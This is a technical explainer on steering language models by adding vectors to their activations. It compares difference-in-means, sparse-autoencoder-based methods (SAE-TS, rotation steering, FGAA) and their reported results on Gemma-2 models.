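# Choosing interventions on language-model activations by their effect on interpretable features

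## Steering a model through its activations

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Activation steering changes what the model writes by editing the intermediate vectors, called activations, while the model runs. It leaves the model's trained weights unchanged, so removing the edit immediately restores the original behavior. Researchers have used the technique to change the topic and tone of a model's output and to make the model more or less likely to refuse a request.

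Steering usually means adding one vector to a model's activations. Choosing the vector is hard because there are a vast number of possible directions, and the only visible effect of some is to damage the text. Some methods select the vector by the interpretable features it changes, and others by the output probabilities it produces. A third group takes a direction directly from example texts, or uses a prompt instead of editing the activations.

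### The residual stream and the steering vector

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one activation for each token position, and each layer adds its own result to that activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

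The attention module (Attn) moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then takes $h'_\ell$, the activation after the attention output is added, and transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, so the activation at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A vector added from outside enters the same sum, so it becomes part of the input to every later layer.

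Steering makes use of this. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The vector stays the same whatever the prompt. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the property.

Weddings have been a common example of steering since *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the word "weddings" and on a blank prompt. They subtracted the blank-prompt activations from the "weddings" activations and added the resulting vector to the model's activations on other prompts. About 2% of completions contained wedding-related words without the vector, and more than 90% did when it was added at the best layer. The vector already worked at the first layer, worked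 best around the sixth, and became less effective in later layers.

The effect of a steering vector depends on its strength as well as its direction. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show the usual pattern with a vector for hair, applied to a sentence that begins with a woman seeing something. At low strength the continuation does not change. At a well-chosen strength the model describes a girl and her messy hair. At high strength it repeats the word "hair" until the text ends. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, saw the same loss of quality at large multipliers and restricted their range for that reason. Too much strength can also make the text less about the intended topic. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, had another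 model rate how far steered text from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, was about a wedding. With the vector from their own method, the rating rose to about 0.75 out of 1 and then fell as they kept raising the strength $\alpha$.

The effect of a given $\alpha$ also depends on the vector, since a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. When gathering their measurements, Chalnev and colleagues corrected for this by setting $\alpha$ separately for each vector, at the value that raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5 above its unsteered level. Others scale the edit by the peak activation of the feature they are amplifying, which *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas inside chat models, describes as a conventional heuristic. The effect of a given $\alpha$ varies between prompts too. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that plain addition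 applies the same edit regardless of how much of the property the activation already contains. Comparing two methods at a single strength therefore shows little, so careful studies test each method over a range of strengths.

### A vector from examples

The simplest systematic way to get $v$ is a difference in means. For weddings, the recipe is to collect texts about weddings and comparable texts about other things, run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract:

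$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i} h(x_i^-)$$

Here $x^+$ are the texts with the property and $x^-$ the texts without it. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the wedding texts averaged (3, 1) while the others averaged (1, 1). The vector is then (2, 0). Its second entry is zero because the two groups have the same average there. Adding the vector at $\alpha = 1.5$ to an activation of (0.5, 2) gives (3.5, 2).

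The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share and keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. If the wedding texts are also more cheerful than the rest, the vector carries cheerfulness too. Panickssery and colleagues guard against this with tightly matched pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, which stands for the behaviour in one and its opposite in the other. The researchers record the activation at that letter. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise that comes from using a single pair, as in the wedding experiment on GPT-2-XL. Chalnev and colleagues use the same name for a looser version that averages over all token positions in two sets of prompts.

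Adding any sufficiently long vector to a model's activations will disturb the output, so a good test of steering needs a control. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares the steering vector with random vectors of the same length, which separates the effect of its direction from the effect of its length. It also fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before scoring any of the test formats.

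### Sparse autoencoders

A difference in means gives a direction for one property but does not show what else that direction represents. To find out, researchers need a way to describe what an activation contains. Individual entries are poorly suited to this because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions, so the concepts share entries.

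A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to unpack them. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature activities, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat h$$

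The function $\sigma$ makes the list sparse. In the widely used JumpReLU version each feature has its own learned threshold $\tau_j$: a value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. Column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_j$, the vector that feature $j$ contributes when it is active, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few such directions plus a constant. In the standard recipe, training minimises

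$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

over a large body of text. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards silence, and $\lambda$ sets the price of one against the other. The dictionary that Chalnev and colleagues used for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features. Other dictionaries, here called cross-layer encoders, cover several layers at once.

Features have no names after training, so a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a description, such as "Wedding/marriage" for feature 4230 in that dictionary. The description covers when the feature fires, which may not match what happens when someone turns it up. Arad and colleagues based their study on this difference.

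The leftover $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. If a researcher switches off one feature, decodes, and compares the result with the untouched model, the comparison mixes the effect of removing the feature with the effect of losing the error. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. Researchers can also leave the error in place, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) does in every edit.

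### Writing a feature and reading a feature

People speak of "steering with an SAE" for two quite different procedures.

The first writes a feature into the model. The researcher raises the activity of feature $j$ by some amount $\delta$, decodes, and adds the error back. The algebra collapses to

$$\hat h + \delta d_j + \varepsilon = h + \delta d_j$$

which is ordinary steering with $v = d_j$ and $\alpha = \delta$. The encoder plays no part in the result. Arad and colleagues use a variant that passes the decoded activation on without restoring the error, so their edit amounts to $h - \varepsilon + \delta d_j$, with $\delta$ set to a multiple of the largest feature activity on the prompt.

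In the second procedure, the researcher reads features to find out what an intervention did. The vector can come from any source, such as a difference in means, an optimiser or a decoder column. The researcher runs the encoder with and without the intervention, and the change in a feature's average activity is the feature effect. Chalnev and colleagues use the SAE mainly to measure these effects.

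Adding a feature's decoder direction to a model's activations can raise other features more than the feature itself. One feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". When Chalnev and colleagues added its direction, the generated text filled with the digits of years, which makes sense because a year often follows a day and month. The features for digits rose, and the month feature was not among the largest effects. Steering with a wedding feature worked better. It raised that feature by 2.35, but it also raised a feature for wedding invitations and venue planning by 2.42. Features for marriage and visiting family rose by 0.74 and 0.71, and a very common feature with no clear meaning rose by 1.06. Some of these changes look like side effects and others look like part of the subject, but the measurements are not enough to tell which are which.

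Passing a steering vector through a sparse autoencoder's encoder produces a list of features, but *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that this list can be misleading. It cites earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which some of the listed features had no apparent link to the steered behaviour, and removing features that looked irrelevant sometimes improved the steering. The encoder learns from whole activations, whereas a steering vector is often a difference between activations and can push some features down. The list cannot show those features because feature activities cannot go below zero.

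### Three places to read a feature effect

Researchers can take the reading at three points, and the same edit can look quite different at each.

Researchers can read the features at the edited layer, immediately after the addition. The result is largely predictable for the feature whose decoder direction was added. Adding $\alpha d_j$ changes the encoder's input to feature $j$ by $\alpha\, w_j \cdot d_j$, where $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction and $w_j$ is its row in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$. In a trained SAE the two vectors normally point in broadly similar directions, because the encoder has to detect what the decoder writes. Their dot product is then positive, so a large enough $\alpha$ carries the feature over its threshold. A rise in a wedding feature at this point shows only that the addition worked arithmetically, because the model's later layers have not yet processed the edit.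 The reading does, however, take little compute and reveal which other features overlap with the vector.

Reading at a later layer in the same pass brings some of the model's own computation into the measurement. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds a decoder direction at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and reads the result with a second SAE at layer 16. For a small edit, the change in a later feature $k$ is roughly

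$$\Delta u_k \approx \alpha\, \nabla_h u_k(h) \cdot d_j$$

that is, the strength times the overlap between the written direction and the direction to which feature $k$ is sensitive. That sensitivity depends on the rest of the activation, and so on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues make the same point in general terms: the decoder direction fixes the immediate change at the edited layer, but it does not determine how the change travels through the attention modules and MLPs above. The reading at layer 16 still includes whatever remains of the added vector itself, because the residual stream carries it along.

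The last option is to read the generated text. Chalnev and colleagues let the steered model write, remove the steering vector, and feed the finished text back through the unedited model, where the encoder reads it. They do the same with text from the unsteered model and subtract:

$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered text}}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered text}}[z]$$

Nobody edits the activations during this reading, so a wedding feature's activation can rise only if the text has changed. The encoder also gets the kind of input it was trained on, at least while the text stays coherent. However, the method takes a lot of computation: the researchers generated 896 completions of 32 tokens for each of the 16,384 features. $y$ also misses any change inside the model that doesn't show up in those short samples.

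### Objectives, and vectors built without one

A feature objective turns such readings into a rule for choosing $v$. Write $y_k(v)$ for the effect of the scaled vector on feature $k$, measured at any of the three places. A simple version, aimed at feature $j$, is

$$J_{\mathrm{feature}}(v) = y_j(v) - \lambda \sum_{k \neq j} |y_k(v)|$$

The first term rewards a rise in the target. The second penalises movement in every other feature, with weight $\lambda$. If the target is weddings, this penalty would count a rise in "marriage" as damage, so the user has to decide which related features to exempt. The penalty can take other forms. Duan, who measures side effects but does not optimise against them, counts the later features that move by more than a threshold and divides the count by the size of the change in the output scores. Without that division, an edit with almost no effect would score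 well because it moves few features.

An output objective needs no dictionary. It scores the vector by the probabilities that the steered model, $p_v$, gives to a wanted token or reply $r$:

$$J_{\mathrm{output}}(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log p_v(r \mid x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,p_v(\cdot \mid x')\big)\big]$$

Steering should produce the change on the prompts $x$ and leave the model's behavior on the prompts $x'$ as it was. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the steered model's predictions have moved from those of the original model $p_0$, and is zero when the two agree. For a whole reply, $\log p_v$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

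The two formulas are general forms, and particular methods change the terms or omit the penalty. The penalty on features can detect an internal change that does not show in the model's output on any test prompt, provided that the dictionary has a feature for the change and the feature is read correctly. The penalty on probabilities detects any shift in the predictions on the prompts $x'$, whether or not anyone can name what changed, but it does not cover other prompts.

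A difference in means is not optimised to produce the intended behaviour or to limit side effects. Turner and colleagues distinguish vectors that researchers compute directly, such as this one, from vectors that they search for, often by gradient descent. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a single GPU to compute a vector directly, and Barez and colleagues note that optimised vectors generally take far more computation. The examples alone determine the direction of a difference in means, but the model's behaviour has a small influence later, when the researcher tries several layers and strengths and keeps the pair that works best.

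Applied to the goal of making a model write about weddings, the three positions are these:

- On the feature view, the best vector is the one that most raises the wedding features while leaving unrelated features still, because a named list of changes lets people see and limit what the edit does.
- On the output view, the best vector is the one that makes wedding text most probable while leaving predictions on other prompts alone, because the output is what anyone wanted to change and measuring it requires no faith in a dictionary.
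- On the view that favours simpler controls, one should subtract average activations on other texts from those on wedding texts, or just ask for weddings in the prompt, and take on a search or a dictionary only where it demonstrably does better.

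## Choosing a vector by the features it changes in the generated text

Adding a feature's decoder direction can fail to produce what the feature detects. Chalnev and colleagues built a steering method in response to cases like this, and their main example is the month feature that makes Gemma-2-2B write the digits of years. The largest change in that case was in a feature with no clear meaning that is active on about 45% of tokens. It rose by 4.58, more than three times as much as the next one, a feature for the number two. The researchers admit to cherry-picking this case, but there are similar ones. For example, steering with a feature that fires on the word "say" raised a feature for "Hello" by 0.82.

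A language model has to predict what comes next, so a feature that detects one thing often helps to produce another. This makes such results less surprising. Chalnev and colleagues saw the same pattern when they started from a wedding feature in an earlier Gemma model and looked for related features in two ways. They found parents and siblings only when searching by similar decoder directions, and ceremonies, venues, photography, in-laws and newly-weds only when searching by similar effects on the text. They chose the members of each group by eye, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the best way to get wedding text is to look for a vector with wedding-like effects, regardless of its direction.

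The researchers use a method called SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS) to find such a vector. They can't measure the effects of every possible vector, so they measure the effects of a large sample, fit a linear formula that predicts how any vector will affect the features, and use the formula to calculate the vector they want.

### Learning to predict feature effects

Chalnev and colleagues sampled 50,000 vectors from the decoder of a second, larger SAE, which has about 65,000 features and was also trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used the smaller SAE, which has 16,384 features, to measure each vector's feature effects in the generated text, which gives one long list of effects per vector.

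The researchers applied each vector at the strength that raises the model's prediction loss by 0.5. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.5 means that this probability falls to about 61% of its former value at a typical position. The researchers therefore compared vectors that do equal damage to the model, whatever their lengths. When they fitted the formula, however, they entered every vector at length one and left the strength out.

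The formula, which they call the effect approximator, is

$$\hat y = xM + b$$

Here $x$ is the steering vector and $\hat y$ is the list of predicted feature effects. The matrix $M$ has one row for each entry of the activation and one column for each feature. Column $M_j$ holds the weights that turn a steering vector into a predicted effect on feature $j$. The formula also adds $b$, a list of constants that doesn't depend on $x$. The researchers fit $M$ and $b$ by minimising the squared difference between predicted and measured effects.

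$b$ makes more sense as a rough estimate of the average effect of steering at this level of damage, regardless of direction, than as the effect of a vector of zeros, which should be nothing. Most of its entries are close to zero. The large ones belong mainly to features that fire very often, including some that respond to the marker at the start of every text and one that responds to repeated patterns. The common feature that rose most in the month example has a positive entry in $b$ (0.34), and so does the common feature that rose by 1.06 in the wedding example (0.85). Some of what looked specific to those two directions may therefore be an effect of steering in general.

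All this requires a great deal of generated text. At the rate of 896 completions of 32 tokens that the researchers used for each feature of the smaller dictionary, the 50,000 training vectors would take

$$50{,}000 \times 896 \times 32 \approx 1.43 \text{ billion tokens}$$

$M$ has to be built again for every new model and every new layer. Once it exists, computing a vector for any of the 16,384 features takes a few lines of arithmetic and no further text.

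### From the formula to a vector

To steer towards feature $j$, SAE-TS uses

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \lambda\,\frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

and then rescales $s$ to length one. The researchers set $\lambda = 1$ throughout.

The first part points in the direction of $M_j$, the target feature's column. Among vectors of length one, this direction gives the largest predicted effect on feature $j$, leaving $b$ aside, because that effect is the dot product of $x$ and $M_j$. The second part is the same for every target. The vector $Mb$ is the direction whose predicted effects most resemble $b$, because the overlap between $xM$ and $b$ equals the dot product of $x$ and $Mb$. Subtracting it counteracts the effects that steering tends to have in general.

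A more obvious way to use the approximator is to set the desired effects to 1 for the target feature and 0 for all others, then solve for $x$. An exact solution rarely exists, because Gemma-2-2B's activations have only 2,304 entries to control 16,384 features. The pseudoinverse of $M$ gives the least-squares solution. Among all vectors with the same predicted effect on the target, this solution has the smallest sum of squared effects on the other features. This criterion is almost the same as the feature objective $J_{\mathrm{feature}}$, but uses squares instead of absolute values.

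A small example shows how the choices differ. Suppose activations have two entries, the dictionary has three features, and the fit gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1\\ 4 & 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = (0, -1, 2)$$

The target is feature 1, whose column (3, 4) has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The product $Mb$ is (2, −2), which normalises to about (0.71, −0.71). Subtracting this from the normalised column gives (−0.11, 1.51), which rescales to about (−0.07, 1.00). The pseudoinverse gives a vector in the direction (3, 1). The predicted effects $xM$, without $b$, are as follows.

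| Vector of length one | Entries | Feature 1 (target) | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target column alone | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Bias-corrected, as in SAE-TS | (−0.07, 1.00) | 3.8 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Pseudoinverse | (0.95, 0.32) | 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The target column moves feature 1 the most, but the pseudoinverse moves the other two features the least relative to its effect on feature 1. For each unit of effect on feature 1, the other two move by a total of 0.38 with the pseudoinverse, 0.44 with the target column, and 0.55 with the bias-corrected vector. By these numbers, the bias-corrected vector, which SAE-TS uses, is the worst of the three.

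Steering in this example tends to lower feature 2 by 1 and raise feature 3 by 2, and the bias-corrected vector pushes both in the opposite direction. It therefore looks better when $b$ is included, with a total change in the two unwanted features of 2.9, compared with 3.2 for the target column and 3.3 for the pseudoinverse. But it still has the weakest effect on the target, so the example gives no strong reason to prefer it.

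### Why the cleaner vector did worse

In the real experiment, the pseudoinverse averaged only 0.12 over nine topics, on a scale that combines success with coherence. This was no better than the plain decoder direction and well below the 0.36 for SAE-TS. The pseudoinverse scored 0.06 on weddings, where SAE-TS scored 0.54, and almost zero on Christian evangelism, where SAE-TS scored 0.33. It came fairly close to SAE-TS on two topics, anger and wanting to die.

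Chalnev and colleagues attribute the success of the simple column to how they gathered the data. Suppose two directions raise a wedding feature equally per unit of strength, but one also disturbs many other features, so it reaches the damage limit at a strength of 40 while the other reaches it at 100. If effects grow in proportion to strength, the cleaner direction enters the training data with a wedding effect 2.5 times as large. Both directions have length one in the data, so the cleaner one appears more effective in the fit. The column $M_j$ therefore already favours directions with few side effects, without an explicit penalty for them.

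This explains why the column does well, but not quite why the pseudoinverse does so badly. One possible reason is that the pseudoinverse boosts the directions to which $M$ responds weakly. In the small example, $M$ responds strongly to the direction (2, 3) and weakly to (3, −2). The target column's component along the weak direction is only about 6% as large as its component along the strong one. The pseudoinverse divides the strong component by 28 and the weak one by 2, the squares of $M$'s responses, so the weak component grows to 78% of the strong one. A matrix fitted to thousands of directions has many weak ones, in which the measured effects are small compared with the noise, so much of the resulting vector could be amplified error.

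The target itself may also be a poor one. It requires wedding text that leaves the features for marriage, brides, ceremonies and family unchanged, and such text hardly exists. The steep fall on weddings fits this explanation, although the data do not separate it from the problem of noise. It would help to test a pseudoinverse regularised to limit the effect of the weak directions, and one that allows features related to the target to change.

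*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes SAE-TS as activating a target feature while "actively minimizing collateral activations of other features". Chalnev and colleagues state the same aim, but their final formula has no term that minimises these activations for a given target. Its first part ignores the other features, and its second part is identical for all targets. When the researchers tried an explicit penalty, using the pseudoinverse, the results got worse. SAE-TS is therefore good evidence for measuring what vectors do to the text, but much weaker evidence for penalising every feature outside the target.

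### How well it steers

Chalnev and colleagues tested SAE-TS on the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The nine topics were anger, Christian evangelism, conspiracy theories, French, London, love, praise, wanting to die, and weddings. For each topic and strength, the steered 2B model generated 256 continuations of "I think", each 32 tokens long. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, gave each text two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how well it matched the topic and one for coherence. The researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them.

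Unsteered text from the 2B model scores only 0.64 for coherence, because a small base model rambles. A vector that hit the topic perfectly without harming the text would therefore get a product of about 0.64. SAE-TS reached 0.54 on both London and weddings, which is close to that practical maximum.

In an appendix, the average scores on the 2B model are 0.360 for SAE-TS, 0.217 for the difference in means and 0.129 for the decoder direction. In the main text's table, however, the scores for the difference in means average only 0.123. That table probably still contains some old numbers, because the researchers report in the revised version that they regenerated the results after a reader found a bug in their code for that baseline. Another team later reran the baseline and got 0.220, close to the appendix figure. Based on the main table, SAE-TS scores about three times as high as the difference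 in means, but the true ratio is nearer 1.7.

The lead also varies by topic. SAE-TS beat the difference in means on seven of the nine topics, but London and weddings account for about two-thirds of the total gap. On London, the difference in means scored 0.05 and the decoder direction scored 0.01. On Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories, the difference in means scored slightly higher than SAE-TS.

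On the 9B model, the averages were 0.338 for SAE-TS, 0.253 for the difference in means and 0.218 for the decoder direction. The difference in means scored highest on four topics (Christian evangelism, conspiracy theories, love and wanting to die) and nearly tied on anger. The dictionary for this model had no feature that fires only on London, so the researchers targeted a mixture of three features: large cities including London, cities in general, and the United Kingdom. SAE-TS still scored 0.31 on London, against 0.07 for the difference in means. A person had to devise this workaround, and the method would have no target for a concept with no closely related features in the dictionary.

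Chalnev and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each method and topic, and all of these numbers are the best scores they found. This is fair to every method, and their curves show SAE-TS ahead over a wide range of strengths on most topics. But someone who uses a vector without a judge model to find the best strength will get worse results than the table shows. At strengths well above the best one, the London vector produced text almost exclusively about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The judge rates only topic and grammar, so its ratings don't measure such side effects on content, which were the original complaint about decoder directions.

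As the strength of an SAE-TS vector increases from zero, coherence rises from 0.64 to about 0.71 before falling, which complicates the comparison because neither of the other methods has this initial rise. Chalnev and colleagues traced it to the bias term by steering with $-Mb$ alone. Coherence rose to 0.72 at a strength of 60 and then dropped quickly, whereas random vectors left it flat before lowering it gradually. The researchers suggest that some features track incoherent text and rise when steering degrades the model, and that subtracting $Mb$ lowers them. They also noticed that nearly every text contained a proper noun at a strength of 100, and concede that gpt-4o-mini may simply give higher marks to text with names.

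Whichever explanation is right, this term helped SAE-TS and was missing from the two baselines. It raises coherence by only about 12%, which cannot on its own explain a score 66% above that of the difference in means. But the added coherence might let the researchers steer more strongly before the text becomes incoherent. Adding $-Mb$ to the difference in means would take little work and would show how much of SAE-TS's lead comes from targeting a feature.

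### One rotation for every feature

SAE-TS needs a column in $M$ for its target, which limits it to features in the dictionary that did the measuring. Chalnev and colleagues propose a way round this that they call rotation steering. They look for a single rotation $R$ that turns the decoder directions $d_j$, as closely as possible, into the corresponding columns $M_j$. With decoder directions as the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the calculation is

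$$M W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad R = UV^{\top}, \qquad v = R\,d_i$$

where the first equation is a singular value decomposition. They then normalise $v$ and subtract the normalised $Mb$ as before. The feature $i$ can come from any SAE trained on the same layer, including a much larger one with rarer features.

Rotation steering averaged 0.312 on the 2B model. It did better than SAE-TS on conspiracy theories, French and wanting to die, but far worse on Christian evangelism (0.09 against 0.33) and London (0.27 against 0.54). The average is surprisingly high for a method that applies the same transformation to every feature. It achieves nearly four-fifths of SAE-TS's improvement over the decoder direction. Perhaps the mismatch between what a feature detects and what steering with its direction changes is largely systematic rather than specific to each feature. The bias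 term makes this conclusion less certain too, because rotation steering includes it and the plain decoder direction does not.

### Letting example texts pick the features

SAE-TS also requires someone to choose the target feature by hand. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, replaced that step with examples. Their method, Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA), starts from the same two sets of texts as a difference in means. For love, the first set includes "I love you" and "You're my everything", and the second includes "I don't care" and "Hate". The researchers run each text through the model and the SAE encoder, average the feature activities in each set, and subtract:

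$$v_{\mathrm{diff}} = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_i z(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_i z(x_i^-)$$

where $z(x)$ is the average feature activity over the tokens of text $x$. Here the encoder reads ordinary activations, and the subtraction comes afterwards. This avoids the trouble that *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* identified with encoding a finished steering vector, and features that are less active in the wanted texts keep their negative values.

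Three filters then shorten the list. The first removes every feature that is active on more than 1% of tokens, because these features dominate the difference but have little to do with the topic. The second removes features that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. The third keeps only the $n_1$ largest positive and $n_2$ largest negative entries.

Soo and colleagues eventually set $n_2$ to zero because negative features often made the steering worse. The praise example suggests why. Its positive features are mostly related (encouragement, admiration, good wishes, recommendations), while its negative features include crime, sarcasm, fatigue and possessive pronouns. Texts that lack praise can be about anything, and suppressing a random mix of other subjects interferes with ordinary writing.

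Some unrelated features pass the filters. The strongest entry in the target for praise is a feature for sentence openers and transitional phrases, at 3.13, compared with 2.06 for positive feedback. A feature for mathematical notation comes fifth. A person can see these entries in the list and delete them, which isn't possible with a raw difference in means.

The last step reuses the approximators that Chalnev and colleagues had trained and published:

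$$v = \frac{M v_{\mathrm{target}}}{\lVert M v_{\mathrm{target}}\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

This is SAE-TS when $v_{\mathrm{target}}$ contains a single feature. If it contains several, the first part is a weighted combination of their columns. Soo and colleagues worked only at layer 12 because approximators for other layers were not available and collecting the data for them takes a long time.

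They used the same nine topics and the same judge, with 100 texts per vector. They repeated the steering and the scoring but not the training of the approximators, so their study is also a partial check on the earlier one.

| Average best score | 2B, Chalnev and colleagues | 2B, Soo and colleagues | 9B, Chalnev and colleagues | 9B, Soo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
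| Difference in means | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | – | 0.470 | – | 0.398 |

FGAA clearly improved on the earlier results for the smaller model, where it came first on eight of nine topics. Its largest gain was on praise, where it scored 0.59 against 0.27 for SAE-TS. On the 9B model it came first on four topics, and more than half of its average lead over SAE-TS came from the topic of love. The difference in means was the best method on that model for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories.

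Soo and colleagues tuned FGAA's $n_1$ separately for each topic, an advantage the other methods lacked. They tried every value from 1 to 8, generated 30 texts for each, and kept the best value, using the same topics that supply the final scores. They did not try eight candidate features per topic for SAE-TS. Some of FGAA's gain therefore reflects tuning, and a user with a new topic would have to repeat the sweep to get similar results.

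The sweep also gave an accidental measure of noise. For anger on the 9B model, it selected only the feature that SAE-TS used, so the two methods had identical vectors, yet they scored 0.212 and 0.236. A difference of about 0.02 on one topic is evidently noise, so FGAA's lead on London (0.343 against 0.341) is too small to be meaningful. Another of the paper's findings may also be noise. Soo and colleagues report that dividing $v_{\mathrm{target}}$ by the sum of its absolute values works better than dividing it by its length, and they are unsure why. Under their own formula, the choice can't make a difference, because any such factor cancels when they normalise $M v_{\mathrm{target}}$.

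They also found that FGAA and SAE-TS vectors are nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 on the 2B model and 0.93 on the 9B model. They take this as a sign that the two methods converge independently on similar solutions. But both methods subtract the same vector, $Mb/\lVert Mb\rVert$, and give it the same weight as the target part. If the target parts were orthogonal to that shared vector and to each other, the full vectors would still have a similarity of 0.5. If the target parts are orthogonal only to the shared vector, a similarity of 0.89 between the full vectors corresponds to about 0.78 between the target parts, which are then still similar, but less so than the full vectors.

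The comparison may also understate how well the baseline, difference in means, can work. The example sets that Soo and colleagues print for love and conspiracy theories have ten short texts on each side, and the two sides differ in much more than topic. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of closely matched pairs. If Soo and colleagues computed the baseline from lists this short, they tested a rough version of the method. FGAA works better with a small, untidy set of examples, which is useful, but a larger, more closely matched set might narrow the gap.

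### The price in general ability

Soo and colleagues also tested how steering affects the model's other abilities, using only the 2B model. They measured perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on 100 web texts while steering with vectors for all nine topics. They also gave the model two multiple-choice exams while steering with vectors for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories. The exams were MMLU, with five questions from each of its 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer choices per question.

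Perplexity stayed near its normal level up to a strength of about 40 for every method except the decoder direction, which raised it sooner. At higher strengths, perplexity rose for all methods. MMLU scores stayed close to the baseline below a strength of 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and approached zero at higher strengths. Guessing would earn about 25%, so a score near zero presumably means the model had stopped giving recognisable answers.

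These strengths are comparable with those in the topic tests because the researchers always scale the vectors to length one and add them at the same layer. On the 2B model, the best strength was 80 for love with FGAA and 100 for London with SAE-TS. Both fall in the range where exam scores drop sharply. Neither topic was part of the exam tests, so the comparison is inexact, but the model seems to have lost much of its general ability at the strengths that do best in the topic tests. The coherence rating barely reflects this loss, because a text can be grammatical and on topic even when the model can no longer answer questions.

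The tests don't show which method does the least damage for a given amount of steering, because Soo and colleagues compare methods at equal strength. A method that reaches the topic at strength 40 is preferable to one that needs 100, even if both do the same damage at each strength. Comparing methods at equal topic scores would show this. The researchers suggest that FGAA makes more precise edits, because MMLU-Pro scores rose slightly at low strengths for the other three methods but stayed level for FGAA. With only ten questions per category, a few lucky answers could produce such a rise.

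### Chat models

Both studies used base models and harmless topics. Chalnev and colleagues named chat models and safety-relevant behaviour as the next step, and Soo and colleagues proposed trying FGAA on flattery, hallucination and refusal. There still seems to be no published test of either method on a chat model. This is a large gap in the evidence for SAE-TS, because most people who want to control a model's behaviour are working with a chat model, which they can also simply instruct. Steering can't be compared fairly with an instruction on a base model that continues "I think".

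*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct preoccupied with the Eiffel Tower, found that steering several relevant features at once was only marginally better than steering one well-chosen feature. A plain instruction in the system prompt worked better than either. The marginal benefit of steering several features contrasts with FGAA's gains from combining them, although the experiment held feature activities at fixed values and did not use an effect approximator.

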